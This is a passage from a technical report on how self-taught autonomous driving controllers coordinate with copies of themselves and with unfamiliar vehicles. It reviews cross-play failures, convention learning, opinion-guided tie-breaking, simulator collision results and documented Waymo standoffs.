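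Some of these cultures were more efficient than others. The team measured the difference by dividing the total penalty in the worst outcome by that in the best one they found, including outcomes from cars trained centrally as a group. The penalty covered time, comfort and keeping a distance. The ratio, an estimate of what game theorists call the price of anarchy, was between 1.18 and 1.28 at the junction and between 1.16 and 1.41 at the merge. Selfish learning therefore led to a total penalty up to 41% higher than that of the best outcome found.

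These figures are probably too low, because they come from only five to ten training runs per scenario, counting only runs that settled, and more runs might have produced worse cultures. Zanardi and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the ratio for a simplified version in which each car commits to its whole path in advance. If the cost of being near others rises in proportion to their number, the ratio is at most 2.5. If each car's own costs, such as time and comfort, are also at least as large as its cost of being near others, the limit falls to 1.6. The proof applies to cars that have already settled on compatible behaviour, as cars from the same training run usually have.

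## What happens when a car meets others it did not train with?

Zanardi and colleagues' cars developed a different driving culture in each training run, but cars from the same run were used to one another. On a public road, a car also meets vehicles from other training runs and other companies. Researchers imitate this with cross-play, which tests controllers from separate training runs together.

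### Two opposite failures

Two cars can fail because their habits differ, or because they have the same habits. Which of these causes trouble depends on the encounter.

In the passing game, two cars always get past each other if they run copies of one controller that always goes left or always goes right. If each car's controller instead comes from a separate training run that settled on left or right by chance, they succeed half the time.

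The reverse is true on a narrow road with one waiting bay, where one car has to pull in while the other drives through. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, reduce this to two robots that start side by side, with one charging bay to the left and another to the right, each with room for one robot. If both robots run the same controller with a fixed response, and the situation looks the same to each of them, they always choose the same bay, because the same input gives the same output. Copies therefore always fail here, while two robots with habits picked at random succeed half the time.

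Exact symmetry is rare on a road, but two cars in nearly symmetric situations can still make the same choice. In the earlier crossing example, the cars were 0.2 seconds apart and both braked.

The usual remedy is to make the cars different in advance, for example with a priority rule. Qi and colleagues object that a rule works only if the other car follows it too, and that if both cars run the same controller and it claims priority, both will claim it. Random choices would eventually lead identical cars to act differently, as in the passing game, but on a narrow road each failed attempt can leave both cars blocking each other.

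### Training runs that disagree

The clearest demonstration of clashing habits uses a simple simulation. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten cars on a small grid of roads. At each step, a car could move in one of four directions or stand still. It could sense the direction of its goal and any nearby cars. It earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 points for hitting another car. The collision penalty had to rise gradually over the first half of training, because otherwise the cars could get stuck never moving.

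Lerer and Peysakhovich repeated the training 20 times. In some runs the cars learned to drive on the left and in others on the right, although nothing in the reward favoured either side. They then put one car from one run among nine cars from another. Its reward was about the same as before if the two runs had settled on the same side, and lower if they hadn't.

Their remedy is to show the learner a few examples of how the group it will join behaves. The ten cars still train together in simulation, but car $i$ now maximises

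$$J_i + w \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

Here $J_i$ is its expected total reward, as before, and $D_i$ is a short list of situations $s$, each paired with the action $a$ that a member of the existing group took in it. The second term is larger when the controller is more likely to take the same actions, and $w$ sets the weight of that term.

Twenty observations, two for each of the ten cars, were enough to steer training to the right convention. Training a car only to imitate those 20 observations failed, because they are far too few to teach it to drive. Self-play teaches the car to reach goals without crashing, so the observations only have to indicate which of two conventions to use.

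The method can also find conventions that self-play misses. In a hunting game, two players earn the most if they hunt a stag together, but a player who tries this alone gets nothing. Self-play alone never produced joint hunting, but adding a moderate number of observations of a player who hunts the stag often did. However, the method assumes that the group already has a stable convention, and this would not be true if the other cars were still learning.

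Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) produced a similar clash between language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for an emergency vehicle, which tell drivers to move right, and another on Indian rules, which in their setup tell drivers to move left. Another model described a simulated two-lane road to both copies, and each chose a move such as "move to right lane". Their choices blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two untuned copies.

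GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and warn that it may not reflect cars with real sensors and continuous steering. The researchers also created the conflict by teaching the models opposite rules. A more capable model would face the same problem if it had to move before it could tell which rule the other was following.

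Cars from separate training runs don't always have trouble with each other. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tested simulated cars from runs that differed only in their random starting point. It found that the benefits of its training method persisted, and concluded that the cars had not merely adapted to their own training partners. The result may not extend to cars built by different companies, which differ in much more than a random starting point.

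### Drones that crash into their own copies

The most detailed cross-play numbers come from racing drones, not cars. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 220-gram drones race three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates, at up to 22 metres per second. They all fly in the same direction, no rule requires any of them to give way, and a motion-capture system measures each drone's position and velocity. The main score is race completion, the average share of the race that a drone flies before it crashes.

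Four drones trained independently, each with its own network, in races against the other three. They learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by flying complementary lines around the track. When the researchers then raced each network against copies of itself, the completion rate dropped to about 60%.

The likely reason is that each network had learned one role in a group of four. A drone that always takes the inside line is safe as long as the others stay off it, but four copies of that drone will all take that line. Drones that had trained alone, without sensing opponents, did even worse. Four copies chose the same fastest line and had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate.

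The best results came from a league, in which one network learns against a changing set of opponents. In 75% of cases, the opponents were earlier versions of the network, mostly recent ones. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 controllers, four that had trained alone and 16 taken from the independently trained group at various stages. A drone learns from racing the earlier versions how to handle opponents that compete for the same line, and the pool exposes it to reckless opponents and unfamiliar lines.

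Four copies of the league-trained network completed about 90% of the race, as did four copies of a network trained only against its own earlier versions. The league's extra opponents therefore made little difference in races of this size. They helped in larger races, where completion fell faster without them, but eight copies of the league-trained network still completed only 56%.

Part of that fall comes from crowding, because no drone had trained with more than three opponents. If every opponent added the same risk, going from three to seven would lower completion from 90% to just under 80%. The actual fall was much larger, perhaps because the gates became bottlenecks or the network had never encountered such a dense pack. The test can't separate these causes.

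The researchers also ran 64,000 four-drone races with opponents drawn from every training method. The league-trained drones completed more of the race than any others, and their average lap took only 0.03 seconds longer than that of the drones trained alone. However, many of the opponents, though new to the league-trained drones, had been trained with the same methods as the league's own pool.

A human pilot is a better test of how drones handle an unfamiliar opponent. Three league-trained drones raced the five-time Swiss champion four times. They completed 92% of the race on average, and none collided with the champion's drone. But the champion was usually behind them, so they seldom had to avoid an opponent flying unexpectedly in front of them.

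### Can varied training partners prepare a car for anyone?

Training with a variety of cars makes a controller more robust, but Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that it doesn't solve the problem of incompatible conventions. Suppose a car trains half the time among cars that keep left and half among cars that keep right. No single habit suits both groups, so the car does well only if it can work out which group it is in before choosing a side. In steady traffic, a controller with a memory could do this easily from the cars it has already passed, but on an otherwise empty road, the first oncoming car might be its only evidence.

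Gigaflow and the Tartu simulation both randomise rewards to vary how their cars drive. Sisask and colleagues found that this produced the range of driving styles they wanted. But they say one likely reason their cars did worse than Gigaflow on outside tests is that the cars relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

A car that pulls out in front of another running a copy of its software usually gets a familiar response, but a car running other software may respond late or not at all. Randomised rewards may not prevent reliance on that familiar response, because a careless copy still reacts to the same cues as a careful one.

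*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* also criticises how much work Gigaflow took to make cars drive naturally. It needed nine individually tuned reward terms as well as its randomisation. A car rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

### Anchoring the car to human driving

The alternative is to keep the plain reward and pull the controller towards recorded driving, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich did with 20 observations. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* does this in two stages. It first trains a network, called the anchor, to imitate a small set of recordings. Then it trains the controller from scratch by self-play, adding a penalty to the usual loss:

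$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + w\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right].$$

Here $\tau(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the anchor would choose action $a$ after observing $o$, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the controller would. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as the controller makes the anchor's usual actions less likely.

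Suppose the anchor in the passing game goes right 95% of the time. A controller that does the same has a divergence of 0, one that picks sides at random has 0.49, and one that goes left 95% of the time has 2.65. Keeping left and keeping right earn the same reward if everyone does it, so even a small weight $w$ can be enough to make controllers favour the right.

The controllers trained for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The researchers then tested them in 10,000 recorded scenes absent from their training data. One car ran the controller, and all the other road users replayed their recorded movements.

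| Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Using half an hour of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. A large imitation model that learned from 52 days of recordings, without self-play, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. In one scene, the controller without an anchor drives through narrow gaps, while the anchored one waits for the other cars to pass.

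The benefit is smaller than the first column suggests. Anchored cars left the road about twice as often, which offsets more than half of the improvement in at-fault collisions. They also collided less often when driving among copies of themselves, at 0.2% with 30 minutes of recordings and 1.0% without any. The gap in total collisions between driving among copies and driving among recorded traffic therefore stayed about the same, at 1.8 and 1.7 percentage points. The main evidence that anchoring made the cars more compatible with people, and not just better drivers, is the drop in at-fault collisions.

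The replayed traffic can't react, as in Bouzidi and colleagues' test, so the results don't cover encounters in which two drivers have to settle who goes first. Some replayed cars also hit the tested car from behind, so the researchers count at-fault collisions separately.

In *SPACeR*, from October 2025, the anchor is the large traffic model that also supplies the reward for human-like driving. This model takes the whole scene as input, while the controller has only about 65,000 parameters and uses only what its own car can sense. Used alone, the reward made the cars' behaviour less varied because it always favours the most common action. Adding a KL penalty preserved the variety, which matters because human drivers act differently from one another in the same situation.

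On a standard test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, SPACeR scored 0.741, plain self-play 0.710 and the best imitation model 0.766. SPACeR still reached about 0.73 with a small anchor that scored only 0.64.

This test measures how closely a car's driving resembles the recording, so a high score doesn't show that the car can drive well among cars it did not train with. SPACeR describes a case where the score was misleading. The recorded driver turned into a car park, and the simulated car scored lower because it safely carried straight on. Neither study tested how controllers drive together when different teams have anchored them separately.

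Suppose two teams separately train cars to stay close to recorded human driving. The cars would probably agree wherever human drivers follow a clear convention, as long as both teams used recordings from the same country. Human data helps less where there is no fixed convention. If drivers meeting at a waiting bay pull in about half the time, training on that data pushes both cars towards choosing at random.

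### Watching what the other car does

A car can also delay its choice and watch for signs of what the other car will do. On the narrow road, suppose A thinks B is equally likely to give way or drive on. If cars that give way slow down early 80% of the time, and cars that drive on do so 10% of the time, then seeing B slow down early raises A's estimate of the probability that B will give way from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

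This works if B has already decided whether to go. If B is also waiting to see what the other car does, both may slow down and then set off together, as at the crossing. The cars need a rule that makes a small difference between them grow until one is clearly going and the other is clearly waiting.

Qi and colleagues developed one such rule, an opinion-guided strategy, in response to standoffs between robotaxis from a single company. On the narrow road, it works as follows.

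1. Each car starts with a list of acceptable outcomes. Here there are two: A goes while B waits, or B goes while A waits.
2. Each car keeps a number, called its opinion, which starts near zero. A positive opinion means that it leans towards going first, and a negative one that it leans towards waiting.
3. Each car estimates the other's opinion from its movement, by checking which of the other's acceptable manoeuvres best matches its velocity.
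4. Each car adjusts its own opinion away from the other's.
5. After a short interval, the car acts on the sign of its opinion. Its movement then gives the other car clearer evidence.

The fourth step does most of the work. In Qi and colleagues' simplest example, the opinions $z_A$ and $z_B$ change at the rates

$$\dot z_A = -3z_A + 3\tanh\big(3(z_A - z_B)\big), \qquad \dot z_B = -3z_B + 3\tanh\big(3(z_B - z_A)\big).$$

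The first term pulls each opinion back to zero. The second pushes it away from the other car's opinion, and the function tanh limits the push by keeping its own value between −1 and 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate at which the difference $\delta = z_A - z_B$ changes:

$$\dot\delta = -3\delta + 6\tanh(3\delta) \approx 15\,\delta \quad \text{for small } \delta.$$

The difference therefore grows exponentially. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches 0.1 after about 0.3 units of time, and the opinions soon settle near +1 and −1. Adding the equations shows that the sum of the opinions shrinks to zero, so the cars can't both settle on going first.

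If B has already decided to go, its opinion stays near +1 and pushes A's to −1, so A waits. If both cars run the same controller and neither has a preference, a tiny difference in their positions or measurements determines which one goes. The method depends on this difference, because $\delta$ would otherwise stay at zero, but real sensors are noisy enough to provide one.

Qi and colleagues tested the strategy in a simulated corridor with a side path, where two cars had to swap places. They compared it with a strategy of always aiming for one particular outcome, and with a rule that gives priority to the car closer to the narrow part. Each figure is the share of 100 runs that succeeded.

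| Car 1 | Car 2 aims for outcome A | Car 2 aims for outcome B | Car 2 uses the priority rule | Car 2 is opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for outcome A | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| Aims for outcome B | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Uses the priority rule | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| Opinion-guided | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The priority rule failed in about a quarter of the runs even when both cars used it. When the two cars are almost equally close, noise and delay can give them different results for which is closer. The opinion-guided cars can also briefly misread each other, but the growing difference usually leads them to compatible roles. A hundred successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

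In a simulated motorway merge, an opinion-guided car merged safely in all 100 trials against cars with a randomly chosen fixed speed, and in another 100 against cars that used the same strategy with a random preference for going first or second. In a further simulation, it also coped with a car that kept switching between fast and slow.

### What the opinion-guided strategy assumes

The other car has to be willing to cooperate, which Qi and colleagues define as always choosing an action that could be part of an acceptable outcome. They argue that hostile driving is rare in traffic, which seems reasonable, but the definition also excludes a car that has broken down in the corridor.

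Willingness alone isn't enough either, because the guarantee covers only partners that have fixed their choice or that react in a compatible way. Suppose A always does the opposite of what B seems to intend, while B tries to do the same as A. Each of B's possible actions could be part of an acceptable outcome, but no pair of opinions satisfies both rules, so the cars keep reacting to each other and never settle. Two companies would at least have to agree on which situations call for opposite roles.

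The cars also need to know more than position and velocity. Both must work from the same list of acceptable outcomes, and in the corridor test each car knew the other's destination, which the vehicles in this problem normally can't sense. The opinions must settle before the cars have to act, and at high speed there is less time for that.

The analysis's largest restriction is that it covers only two cars choosing between two options. Qi and colleagues simulated ten cars in a cramped neighbourhood, and all of them reached their goals without a collision or a deadlock, but the simulation assumed that no car ever met more than one other at a time. The method relies on cars doing the opposite of each other, which is impossible when three meet at one narrow passage. Each car can only go or wait, so at least two of the three must do the same thing.

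## How safely do self-taught controllers drive in simulated traffic?

Gigaflow has the strongest result. In a long simulation, its cars averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of non-stop driving, between incidents (any collision or departure from the road). For human drivers, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

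Every car in the simulation that produced the 3 million km figure ran the same network, so the figure isn't an estimate of how far the controller would get in real traffic. The network had collisions far more often among cars run by other software.

### Three million kilometres among copies

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set up the long test to be as safe as possible. In training, careful drivers shared the road with reckless ones, but in the test, every car had the highest collision penalty. The cars chose a movement 15 times a second, compared with about three times in training, and their movements no longer included random errors. They also measured every vehicle as 10 centimetres larger on each side, as a safety margin. All the vehicles were between 2 and 5.5 metres long and at least 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians, bicycles or buses.

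The traffic was also light. Each map had 50 cars, and the eight training maps had an average of 17 km of lanes. If the test used the maps equally, there was on average one car for every 340 metres of lane. The cars averaged about 20 km/h, including stops.

These settings suit the test's purpose of showing that Gigaflow can simulate city traffic for long periods without accidents. Developers who test other software in simulated traffic need the simulated vehicles not to cause collisions themselves. But a good controller, easy conditions and other vehicles that respond exactly as the controller has learned to expect all contributed to the result, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

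### The same network among other software

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also ran the network, without further training, in three simulators where other software drives the surrounding cars: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. In CARLA, the other cars follow rules and can change lanes, and the test routes include staged hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly running into the road. In nuPlan and Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, the other cars start from recorded positions and adjust their speed to whatever is in front of them.

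The network beat the best earlier systems in all three simulators, although each of those systems was specialized for one simulator. It averaged 94.7 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, where the previous best was 88.3. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, where the previous best was 92.2, and 99.2 on Waymax, where the previous best was 94.3.

Yet the controller collided with other vehicles 0.07 times per kilometre on one set of CARLA routes and 0.08 times on another. That is about once every 13 km, more than 200,000 times as often as in the long test. On the third set, it had no such collisions.

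The staged hazards and the other cars' driving each explain part of this. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 33% of the network's infractions in CARLA were gridlocks caused by CARLA's own traffic, and 20% involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react to anyone. Another 16% came from imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights.

The team went through every collision in the other two simulators. On Waymax there were 187 in 44,097 scenes. They judged that 55.6% were unavoidable because another car did something like swerve into theirs, and that 41.7% had already begun when the scene started. That left five collisions that the network caused and could have avoided. The scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total, so the network caused about one avoidable collision every 20 hours.

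Even on this generous count, the twenty hours from driving among other cars is thousands of times shorter than the 17.5 years from driving among copies. The recorded scenes include merges, turns across traffic and encounters with cyclists, and may well be harder than average driving. The developers also judged their own network's collisions, although they published videos of them.

### The attempt in Tartu

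Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen tried to build a similar system with open-source software, because they want to put a self-taught controller on the streets of Tartu. They trained two networks, one with memory and one without, each for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. Both did much worse than Gigaflow.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu, no memory | Tartu, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA score, official test routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
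| CARLA score, LAV routes | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| CARLA score, Longest6 routes | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Vehicle collisions per km (same three sets) | 0.07, 0.00, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.16, 0.10, 0.38 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% | 4.32% |
| Waymax score | 99.16 | 96.35 | 93.61 |

The CARLA score is a poor measure of collisions because it is the percentage of the route the car completes, reduced by a penalty for every infraction, including running red lights and stop signs. The network without a memory ran between two and four red lights per kilometre by CARLA's definition, which explains much of its low score, but its rate of collisions with vehicles was close to Gigaflow's.

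That rate is based on only 15 collisions. Sisask and colleagues report that five were side-swipes, another three happened while the car was in the oncoming lane to pass someone, and two happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop. In three more, a CARLA car hit it from behind. One was a head-on collision with a CARLA car that had strayed into oncoming traffic, and one began before the route started. So the controller was probably responsible for around ten.

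The cars also failed without crashing. In 45% of the CARLA runs they left their route, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In 17% they got stuck, either in the head-on standoffs described earlier, where both cars brake and stay put, or in the middle of a tight turn they had room to finish.

### Relying on others to give way

The standoffs and some of the failures on Waymax fit the earlier explanation that the Tartu cars rely too heavily on others to cooperate. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures that Sisask and colleagues examined, their car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

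A staged test in the Tartu simulation shows the same reliance more clearly. The team set up 63 encounters in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road, where it had to yield at a line. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the main-road car gave way to the side-road car.

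The team then hid the line from the cars and repeated all 63 encounters. The order changed in only one, so the cars were evidently using their positions and speeds, not the line, to settle who went first. The 59% doesn't show a preference for the side road either, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

When every car runs a copy of the same controller, a side-road car that doesn't wait is harmless, since all the cars decide who goes first in the same way. But a human driver on the main road expects the side-road car to wait. If it doesn't, avoiding a crash depends entirely on how quickly the human brakes.

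Gigaflow's developers wanted a driver that doesn't need others to cooperate, so they made some of the training traffic erratic. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The other cars could not predict either behaviour from their measurements. Sisask and colleagues randomised their cars' rewards and handling but describe no erratic drivers. Training with erratic traffic could explain much of the difference in how the two systems cope with unfamiliar drivers, but nobody has tested this by adding such traffic to the Tartu simulation.

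### Size and amount of training

Both Tartu networks are about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. In early experiments, Sisask and colleagues found that larger networks were hardly more capable, so they kept the small ones, which train faster. Size could still be a cause, because a larger network may need much longer training before it performs better.

Experience is a more likely cause. The network without a memory learned from 57 years of driving, the one with a memory from 630 years, and Gigaflow's from 9,500. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their network at several stages of training on a motorway where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. After the equivalent of 48 years, cars in the far lane usually failed to merge. After 95 years they sometimes succeeded, and after 950 years every car got through in all 100 trials. By this standard, the network with 57 years of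 experience stopped training just as the ability to merge was starting to appear.

Experience can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Tartu network with 630 years of driving had more collisions than the one with 57. The two networks differ in both design and memory, so this comparison doesn't show what caused the extra collisions.

### Does it help to practise against copies?

Self-play can produce fairly reliable driving with far less computing than Gigaflow used. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues trained a network with about 50,000 parameters for a day on one graphics processor. The network had no memory and sensed other cars only within 50 metres. A copy of it drove each car, up to 64 per scene, in nine-second scenes based on Waymo's recordings.

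In 10,000 scenes that the network hadn't trained on, 99.8% of the cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Many of these cars started right next to their goals and only had to stay put. Among the other cars, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. Each drive lasted nine seconds, so a 0.5% collision rate means one collision every 30 minutes of driving.

Cornelisse and colleagues compare this with the best models that imitate recorded traffic. Cars driven by those models collided in 5 to 6% of scenes, although the recorded drivers almost never collided. But the researchers also point out that the rate per scene can be high even when the rate per car is low. In about 9% of the test scenes, at least one car collided, left the road or failed to arrive.

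None of this shows that practising against copies is better than practising against simpler traffic, but *DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, compared the two. The team trained a network with 5.7 million parameters to drive one car while the surrounding vehicles either replayed recordings or followed simple rules. In a second version, copies of the network also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles.

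On six nuPlan tests, the network that trained alone averaged 93.01 out of 100. Four self-play versions averaged 93.11, 92.40, 92.29 and 92.24. The best of these led by only 0.10 points, much less than the 0.87-point range among the self-play versions. The three lower-scoring versions trained with added disturbances or other variations, including sudden braking by the car in front.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because self-play used a quarter as many parallel simulations but ran for twice as many updates. Still, a large advantage for self-play would probably have appeared on this test. The network that trained alone also scored 94.25 on the nuPlan test, where Gigaflow scored 93.8, although it had trained on nuPlan's recordings, which Gigaflow never used.

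The Xiaomi team's explanation is that nuPlan doesn't reward skill in dealing with other drivers. Its background cars follow a simple rule that only adjusts their speed, so a controller gains little from having trained with cars that negotiate. The team uses self-play for the controllers it puts on real roads, because real drivers do respond to other cars. This reasoning is plausible, but the nuPlan scores can't confirm it. High scores on such benchmarks are equally weak evidence that Gigaflow's controller can negotiate with unfamiliar drivers.

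### Dense traffic

Cornelisse and colleagues found that the test scenes with the most collisions were mainly junctions, fast motorways and crowded scenes, where one car has to let another pass or make room for it. Time pressure made collisions worse, because cars had nine seconds to reach their goals and those with distant goals tried to squeeze through gaps that were too small.

Density affects safety partly through the number of pairs of cars that could collide. Ten cars form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of cars in the same space roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

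Learning also gets harder as scenes get more crowded. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an update improves some cars, they take different paths, which creates new conflicts for the rest. With more cars, more of them depend on one another, so a crowded scene remains difficult for longer. This is again non-stationarity, even though all the cars share one network.

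More practice in crowded scenes does not always help. Koprulu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what a network should practise next. With 1,000 training scenes, the network learned more slowly from concentrating on the most crowded scenes than on the emptiest ones, and both approaches were slower than most methods that picked scenes according to the network's current performance. With 80,000 scenes, concentrating on crowded ones did as well as the best of these methods. The number of scenes probably matters because a small set contains few crowded ones, so the network sees the same ones repeatedly.

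### Narrow and symmetric passages

Self-taught cars can learn to share a bottleneck with copies of themselves. Besides the motorway merge, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a junction without traffic lights where road closures force three streams of traffic into one. Early in training, only the cars turning right got through, but by the end all the cars reliably did. The team also says a small reward for moving forwards helped the cars avoid gridlock, presumably because it made waiting for others to move less rewarding.

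The same network got stuck in CARLA when other software drove the surrounding cars. The Tartu networks also got stuck, up to 1.4 times per kilometre. In these simulators a controller meets cars that never back up or squeeze to one side, so it may have to reverse to let them through. A car that has practised only with cooperative copies of itself has had little reason to learn this.

None of these tests isolates perfectly symmetric encounters. Random starting positions make exact ties rare, so a controller could handle thousands of random encounters and still have no good way to break a tie.

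### Hidden vehicles and faulty sensors

The best results all come from simulators in which cars detect their neighbours almost perfectly. Gigaflow doesn't explicitly model occlusion, where a wall or a parked lorry hides another vehicle. In training, its cars receive only the 20 nearest vehicles within 200 metres, but this limit removes the farthest vehicles, so it doesn't reproduce occlusion, which can hide even the nearest one.

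In the recorded scenes of nuPlan and Waymax, cars can appear at the last moment and the measurements contain errors, but Gigaflow's network still scored well. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Nine of them were unavoidable because of invalid starting positions or sensor noise, such as a vehicle suddenly appearing inside the controlled car's outline. Sisask and colleagues consider their own assumption of perfect detection a more fundamental limitation than the failures they found, and they plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to the training.

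The effect of a hidden car is easy to calculate for the crossing discussed earlier. Suppose a wall hides car B until car A is 10 metres from the point where their paths cross. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop from speed $v$, which is 12.5 metres at 10 m/s. Even if A reacts at once, it can't stop in time. To be sure of stopping, it has to approach at no more than

$$v = \sqrt{2 \cdot 4 \cdot 10} \approx 8.9 \text{ m/s}.$$

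If the wall hides B until A is 5 metres away, the limit is 6.3 m/s. If B could radio its position, A could keep driving at 10 m/s and brake early only when B was there. Without messages, A has to slow down every time or risk a collision.

*Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured how messages between vehicles affect learned controllers in dense traffic. A safety filter overrides any movement by these controllers that would break a stated safety condition. Its average intervention rate was 18.7% without messages and 11.4% with them. The controllers had trained with random message delays, and they remained stable on real hardware with different delays.

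This figure counts dangerous choices that the filter caught, so it doesn't show how many collisions the messages would prevent. It is also little help in judging the value of knowing another car's decision, because the messages described the neighbours' current state, such as position and velocity, which a car with a clear view and good sensors would already have. Cars without messages therefore did worse in this experiment mainly because of poor sensing. Sharing plans might help more, especially on a narrow road, where two cars can see each other clearly and still get stuck.

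### Unfamiliar roads

The comparison in CARLA is unfair to the Tartu networks because they had never driven on the test roads, whereas Gigaflow had trained on stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of eight CARLA maps. Neither system had trained on the Waymax maps, and there the gap is smaller but still large. Judging from the scores, the Tartu network without a memory collided or left the road in 3.65% of the scenes, and Gigaflow's network did so in 0.84%.

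*TerraZero* notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps. Its results on real street layouts from several cities are good evidence that a controller can drive on roads it hasn't practised on. Unusual layouts can still be difficult. Roundabouts made up 15% of the worst scenes for Cornelisse and colleagues, and the others included tight corners, narrow lane entries and car parks, which were hardest for large vehicles.

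The team also moved the goals in 13 scenes behind the cars, which required U-turns that the training scenes almost never did. The share of cars that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and the collision rate rose from zero to 10%. After 15 minutes of extra training on these scenes, every car reached its goal. A gap like this can be repaired quickly once someone finds it, but the team tested the retrained network on the same 13 scenes, so it may have learned only those scenes, not how to make U-turns in general.

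The Tartu team's networks had even more trouble with unfamiliar handling than with unfamiliar roads. The first networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. They improved only after the team randomly varied each training car's response to its controls by up to 10%.

A developer who knows where the cars will drive can train them on a simulation of those roads. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* adapts a controller to a new city by self-play on that city's map, without recordings of people driving there. This exposes the controller to the city's road layout but not to local driving habits.

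### How much does a test without collisions prove?

In Tartu, 63 staged encounters produced no collisions. Suppose the true chance of a collision in such an encounter is $p$, and the encounters are independent. The chance of getting through all 63 is $(1-p)^{63}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/63} \approx 0.046.$$

At 95% confidence, the true crash rate could be as high as 4.6% per encounter. At that rate, a car that met one such situation per kilometre would crash about every 22 km. The rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper limit at about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a crash, gives nearly the same answer.

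The team would need about 3,000 encounters without a collision to show that the collision rate is below one in a thousand. A developer would need about 2.5 million km without a crash to show that a car crashes less often than American drivers, who average one crash per 829,000 km. That distance is cheap to simulate, since Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost of a million km in Gigaflow at under five dollars.

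Testing over more kilometres reduces the statistical uncertainty in a collision rate, but only for the kind of traffic tested. The 10,000 scenes used by Cornelisse and colleagues are enough to estimate their network's collision rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. That rate applies only to nine-second scenes without pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, in which copies of one network drive all the cars. More scenes of this kind would not show how the network drives among controllers it did not train with, which would require a cross-play test.

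The trials also have to differ from one another. When Sisask and colleagues repeated their 63 encounters with the line hidden, the cars crossed in the same order in 62 of them. Two runs from the same starting positions are nearly the same trial, so repeating these encounters a thousand times would leave the upper limit close to 4.6%.

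## What has happened when driverless cars met on public roads?

In the documented cases, driverless cars that met on public roads blocked each other or touched at low speed. No injuries are known from these encounters. Much of the evidence is videos and photos posted by passengers and bystanders, which show that the cars got stuck but rarely show why.

Only cars from the same company run essentially the same software. No company is known to let its robotaxis retrain themselves while they drive, so the difficulties of many cars learning at once can't explain these cases.

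### Waymos blocking Waymos

*Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) describes a November 2024 video of two Waymos stuck behind a delivery van in San Francisco. A third Waymo had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, and a fourth was stuck behind the third.

The best-documented case happened in the same city on 6 December 2025. Two Waymos touched and stopped on a dead-end street, and a third blocked the way out, so a man who had just driven out of a garage couldn't leave. According to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), the third car was coming from the other direction and appeared to have stopped when it sensed the other two.

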